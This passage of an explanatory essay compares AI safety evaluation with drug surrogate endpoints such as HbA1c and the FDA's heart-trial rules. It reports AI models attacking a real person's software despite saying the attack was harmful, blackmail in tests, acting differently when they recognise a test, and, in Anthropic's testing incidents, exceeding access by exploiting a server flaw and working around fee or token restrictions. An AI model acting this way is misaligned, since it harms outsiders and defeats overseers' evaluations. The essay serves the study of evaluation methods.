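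In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. Starting just before the model submitted its code, they edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

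Five of the other six models in the experiment also often attacked in settings where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording, because just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a model's answer about an action is a surrogate for the action itself, and a benchmark made of questions would have missed most of this behaviour.

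A randomised study of medical advice found another gap, between how well language models did alone and how well people did when using them, though this concerns usefulness more than safety. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical cases to assess. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The groups were about equally good at deciding what to do next, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

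Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

Raman and colleagues used the study to estimate how far a better benchmark could close the gap. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with questions in patients' own words lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and allowing a real conversation lowered it to 64%. They attribute the final drop, from 64% to 34%, to what people did with the advice. A benchmark could cover the first two steps, but only a study with people could reveal the third. The exact split may not hold elsewhere, and newer models may do better than the 2024 models tested. No participant had the condition in question,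 so even this trial measured a surrogate for health.

### Is Avandia a case of Goodhart's law?

Writers on AI often explain such failures with Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it, and the Avandia case clearly fits only one.

The simplest kind of Goodhart's law is called regressional. Any measure contains some noise, so whoever picks the highest score partly picks good luck. Such luck explains little about Avandia, because HbA1c fell in several trials. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. But HbA1c in the American trials stayed well within the range doctors knew.

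In the adversarial kind, people or systems with their own aims exploit the measure once they know what it rewards. GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data, but nobody gamed the blood test, and patients' blood sugar did fall.

That leaves the causal kind, in which someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Rosiglitazone fits because the mechanism by which it lowered HbA1c also caused fluid retention. This kind of failure needs very little pressure on the measure, and a company that tested a single compound could run into it by chance. Avandia is therefore a weak example of Goodhart's law as most people understand it, that pressure on a measure gradually ruins it.

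AI developers can apply that pressure directly, by training on the measure, and they can do so by accident. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* reports that OpenAI found several standard benchmarks mixed into the training data for GPT-4. A high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. The article compares the problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and changed how the vehicle ran until the test was over. It adds that an AI model might come to do something similar without anyone intending it.

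The article goes too far when it claims that models adapt during an evaluation. A test does not normally change a model unless its developer uses the results in training, and developers can choose not to. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained only two released models on dilemmas that resembled its own test. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

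### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), whereas a blood sample gives the same HbA1c whether or not the patient is in a trial.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Anthropic models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3% and 0%. The later models' written reasoning was also much more likely to mention that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

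A model can also look worse than it is if it treats a test as simulated. In 89% of runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and might have done so less often if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

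People in drug trials also know they are in one. Investigators compare treated patients with a control group who know it too, so most of the effect of knowing cancels out. Comparing two AI models does not remove the effect if one recognises tests more often than the other.

More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced test runs that the models they studied could not reliably tell from real deployment data. It is unclear whether this would work with the newest models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it so often recognised the simulation.

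### Other differences between the drug and the models

HbA1c had far more evidence behind it than any AI benchmark has now. By 1999 doctors had used it for about two decades, and the UK Prospective Diabetes Study had tested it against damage to small blood vessels. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Few benchmark developers had tried to calibrate their scores against anything outside the benchmark.

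A drug also stays the same. The rosiglitazone that the FDA reconsidered in 2013 was the same molecule it had approved in 1999, so every trial in between was evidence about it. OpenAI, by contrast, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. By the time researchers finish a long study of a model, its developer may have replaced it.

AI harms are also more varied than heart attacks. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient had a heart attack, but they are counting one kind of event, and no single count could cover flattery, bad medical advice and an attack on a stranger's software. The amount of harm also depends on how much a model is used. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, and in scenarios about suicide attempts, two models both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. They estimated that one of them still carried about 14 times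 the potential harm of the other, largely because many more teenagers use it.

Some differences make AI easier to study. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days and could withdraw the update from everyone at once, while doctors prescribed Avandia for eight years before the first public estimate of its effect on heart attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues could return a model to the moment before an attack, change what it had been told and run it again, which no investigator can do with a patient.

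## What did required heart trials find, and could AI developers run an equivalent?

The 2007 meta-analysis did not settle whether Avandia caused heart attacks, but it led the FDA to ask for more safety evidence on every later diabetes drug. In July 2008 most of the agency's outside advisers thought companies should rule out an increase in cardiovascular risk of somewhere between 20% and 40%. The FDA published its advice to companies that December in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008).

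Other diabetes treatments also raised concern. FDA (2018) cites muraglitazar, an experimental drug. Of the patients taking it, 1.47% died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of controls. In the ACCORD trial, investigators gave one group of patients an HbA1c target of 6% or less and the other a target of 7% to 7.9%. Better HbA1c went with more deaths, with 257 in the lower-target group and 203 in the other (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.01 to 1.46), though the trial could not separate the effect of lower blood sugar from that of the drugs used to achieve it.

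### How the 2008 guidance worked

Formally, the guidance was a recommendation. In practice the FDA applied it to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not the early data looked worrying. HbA1c remained the main measure of benefit, and the guidance added a separate check for harm. Companies had to count cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and a committee that did not know who was taking the drug had to confirm each one. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for relative risk:

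- **1.8 or above:** the company needed more data before applying for approval.
- **Between 1.3 and 1.8:** the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterwards to bring the figure below 1.3.
- **Below 1.3:** the company would generally not need a further heart trial.

The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

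The size of such a trial depends on the number of events. If the two groups are equal, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√D, where D is the total number of events in both groups. For a drug that has no effect on the heart, a trial has a 90% chance of getting the upper end below the margin if

D = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 1.28 from the 90% chance. The formula gives about 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. Companies planned their trials around these figures. Investigators designed SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide before its approval, to collect at least 122 events. *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that TECOS, a trial of sitagliptin, was expected to need about 14,000 patients and six years to collect 611. Because trials needed a set number of events, companies recruited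 older patients with heart disease, who have more of them.

By the same arithmetic, a drug passes a trial with 611 events if the observed hazard ratio is below about 1.11. A drug that truly raised the risk by 43%, Nissen and Wolski's estimate for Avandia and heart attacks, would almost never pass. But a drug that raised the risk by 20% would pass about one time in six, and one that raised it by 10% would pass slightly more than half the time. The better estimates for Avandia are in that range, so even a trial of this size might have cleared it.

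### What the trials found

The trials produced far more evidence than companies had collected before. The FDA compared the number of cardiovascular events in three drugs' original applications with the number in their later heart trials:

| Drug | Original application | Heart trial |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 |

By October 2018 companies had completed heart trials of eight drugs, and none showed an increase in the combined measure of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes (some trials also counted a few other events). These results are weaker evidence about each kind of event on its own. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* concludes that such trials were generally large enough to detect realistic differences in the combined measure, but not always in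 heart attacks or strokes alone.

The combined measure also left out heart failure, Avandia's best-established harm. RECORD's main result would have met the 1.3 margin even though heart failure doubled. This comparison is only approximate because that result also counted hospital admissions.

The new trials did detect heart failure, because investigators recorded it separately. In a trial of 16,492 patients, those on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure more often than those on placebo. Alogliptin, a drug of the same class, showed a similar increase, but it was not statistically significant. Sitagliptin, also in that class, showed no increase. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* gives a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20). The FDA could not tell whether differences between the drugs or between the trials explained these results.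 It was also unsure why amputations rose in the trials of canagliflozin but not in the trial of empagliflozin, a similar drug.

The SGLT2 inhibitors canagliflozin and empagliflozin, which make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, both reduced cardiovascular events. Empagliflozin mainly reduced cardiovascular deaths, while non-fatal heart attacks changed little. In December 2016 the FDA approved empagliflozin for reducing cardiovascular death in patients with type 2 diabetes and heart disease. This was the first such approval for a diabetes drug, according to Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*. Liraglutide and semaglutide, from another class, also reduced events, but two other drugs in their class did not.

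HbA1c could not have revealed these benefits, because the trials aimed to keep blood sugar similar in both groups by letting doctors adjust patients' other diabetes drugs. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* explains that this stopped differences in blood sugar from obscuring the drugs' other effects. The drugs still changed outcomes when blood sugar was roughly equal, so HbA1c failed Prentice's condition again, this time by missing a benefit.

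### Why the FDA withdrew the guidance

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the trials had found an increased risk of events caused by poor blood supply, and the agency's advisers wanted heart trials to be required only where earlier data gave cause for concern. Under the draft, companies no longer have to rule out a set level of risk for every drug. Instead, the FDA asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year or more and 500 for two. The trials should include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease.

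Avandia would have fallen short of the draft's totals, because the data Misbin reviewed covered about 2,500 patient-years and included 1,005 patients treated for a year. But at the rate Misbin found, even 4,000 patient-years would have produced only about 35 heart attacks among patients on the drug, far too few to detect a 20% increase. The FDA still listed the document as a draft, "not for implementation", in May 2026.

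On one reading, companies spent a decade, and the time of tens of thousands of patients, looking for a danger that barely existed. Turner had told the FDA's advisers in 2007 that Nissen and Wolski's analysis was too poor to be given any weight in a decision. On the other reading, the rule led to one of the most useful discoveries in diabetes care, that empagliflozin prevented deaths. A company could have sold the drug on its HbA1c results alone and might never have paid for a trial large enough to show this.

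The second reading seems stronger. Even the lack of harmful drugs is hard to interpret, because the rule may have led companies to abandon doubtful compounds early, and nobody has counted how many. But the benefits were a by-product of a search for harm, so they don't show that 1.3 was the right margin or that every drug needed its own trial.

Few other surrogates have been checked this thoroughly. In a separate 2024 study in *JAMA*, Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogate markers that the FDA lists as possible grounds for approving drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them (59%), they found no published meta-analysis of the link with any clinical outcome, according to Emory University, where Wallach works. Few of the others had strong evidence. The 22 markers without a meta-analysis may still be reliable, but nobody has pooled the trials to find out.

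### Does a better score predict a better outcome?

Pooling trials of many treatments lets researchers check trial-level surrogacy, which means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this idea to products built on language models. Schultzberg, who works at the streaming company Spotify, treats each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, as the equivalent of a drug trial. Developers can score the change offline with an automated evaluation, and they can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

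Developers often validate an evaluation by checking that it agrees with human judges. Agreement shows that the evaluation scores individual answers much as people would, but not that a change that raises the score will also improve what happens to users. Schultzberg gives the example of a customer-support agent. The evaluation measures whether each reply resolves the request correctly under the company's policy, but the company wants customers not to need a human or come back within seven days. Human judges might agree with every score while customers kept coming back because they found the replies confusing.

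Prentice's condition cannot replace this evidence. Schultzberg proves that the condition can hold within every trial even when a change's effect on the score does not predict whether the outcome will improve. This could happen if higher scores went with better outcomes for some changes and worse outcomes for others.

The way to find out is to collect many past changes with both an evaluation result and an A/B test. The strength of the relationship is measured by R², the share of the variation in effects on users that the effects on the score account for. Random error makes R² look smaller than it is:

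observed R² = true R² × reliability of the evaluation × reliability of the A/B tests

Reliability here means the share of variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between changes. In Schultzberg's example it is 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.5 for the A/B tests, so a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A team that saw 0.24 might wrongly discard a useful evaluation. Schultzberg corrects for this by estimating the random error and subtracting it.

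Suppose the team accepts a 10% risk of launching a change that makes things worse and a 10% risk of rejecting one that would have helped. Even with a true R² of 0.6, it would still need to A/B test 80% of the changes in the example. It could launch 14% and reject 6% on the evaluation alone.

A larger test makes the result more precise, but it doesn't correct for a biased judge. If a language model judges the answers and is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a decline of 0.25 points.

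The calculations also assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones, which Schultzberg calls the paper's strongest assumption. A new generation of AI models could violate that assumption, as rosiglitazone did for HbA1c.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline tests by Upworthy, a media website that had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. A headline's score would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify launching it without a live test, so all 183 changes still needed one. This demonstration is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because Schultzberg deliberately paired a measure of clarity with an outcome that depends on curiosity.

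A team also has to keep validating the evaluation after starting to rely on it. Once the team launches high-scoring changes without a live test, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. The relationship between scores and effects on users could then weaken without any sign in the remaining A/B tests. Schultzberg therefore recommends live-testing a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip the test.

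The main limitation for safety is the choice of outcome. Schultzberg's examples are engagement, revenue and the share of requests resolved, which are themselves surrogates for whether a product is good for people. Users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update tended to like it, so a live test that measured satisfaction would probably have favoured it.

### What a clean test result establishes

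Suppose testers try n times to make a model misbehave and it never does. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 1,000 failures in a million requests.

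*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used test suites. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, so a run without a failure can establish only that the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is useful for common failures, but a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to reach the same standard for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 items.

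Many test prompts are variations on one another, which makes the effective sample smaller still. If each template has 25 versions and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 880 independent ones. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two major benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers would write.

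Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But the testers need to know those two success rates, which means first trying their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The estimate would be too optimistic if the model recognised the campaign and behaved better as a result.

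### Could AI developers run a heart trial?

AI developers could probably run an equivalent trial for common harms. Neither Schultzberg nor Kaur proposes this, but the formula behind the FDA's margins works for any event that investigators can count. If one conversation in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a developer would need the same 611 events to show that a new model raises this rate by less than 30%. That would take about 6 million conversations, divided between the old model and the new one. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect those in days, whereas TECOS took years.

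Finding the 611 events would be harder. A heart attack usually brings the patient to a hospital, but a developer rarely learns what someone did after receiving bad medical advice. Someone would have to follow up with a sample of users and judge what had happened to them without knowing which model each had used, as the FDA's committees did for heart attacks. The users would also have to consent, which companies don't usually ask of people in A/B tests.

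This approach doesn't work for catastrophes. The FDA could wait for 611 cardiovascular events because people with diabetes have heart attacks and strokes whether or not they take a new drug. Nobody could justify comparing two AI models by waiting for even a few AI-assisted epidemics. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

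Realistic tests can provide some of that evidence, but they can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three affected organisations. If each organisation was affected in one run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs, and a test of 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of missing the problem.

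Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

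*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects people outside the company, but Anthropic now has to simulate the websites its models will encounter in real use, and a model may recognise the simulation.
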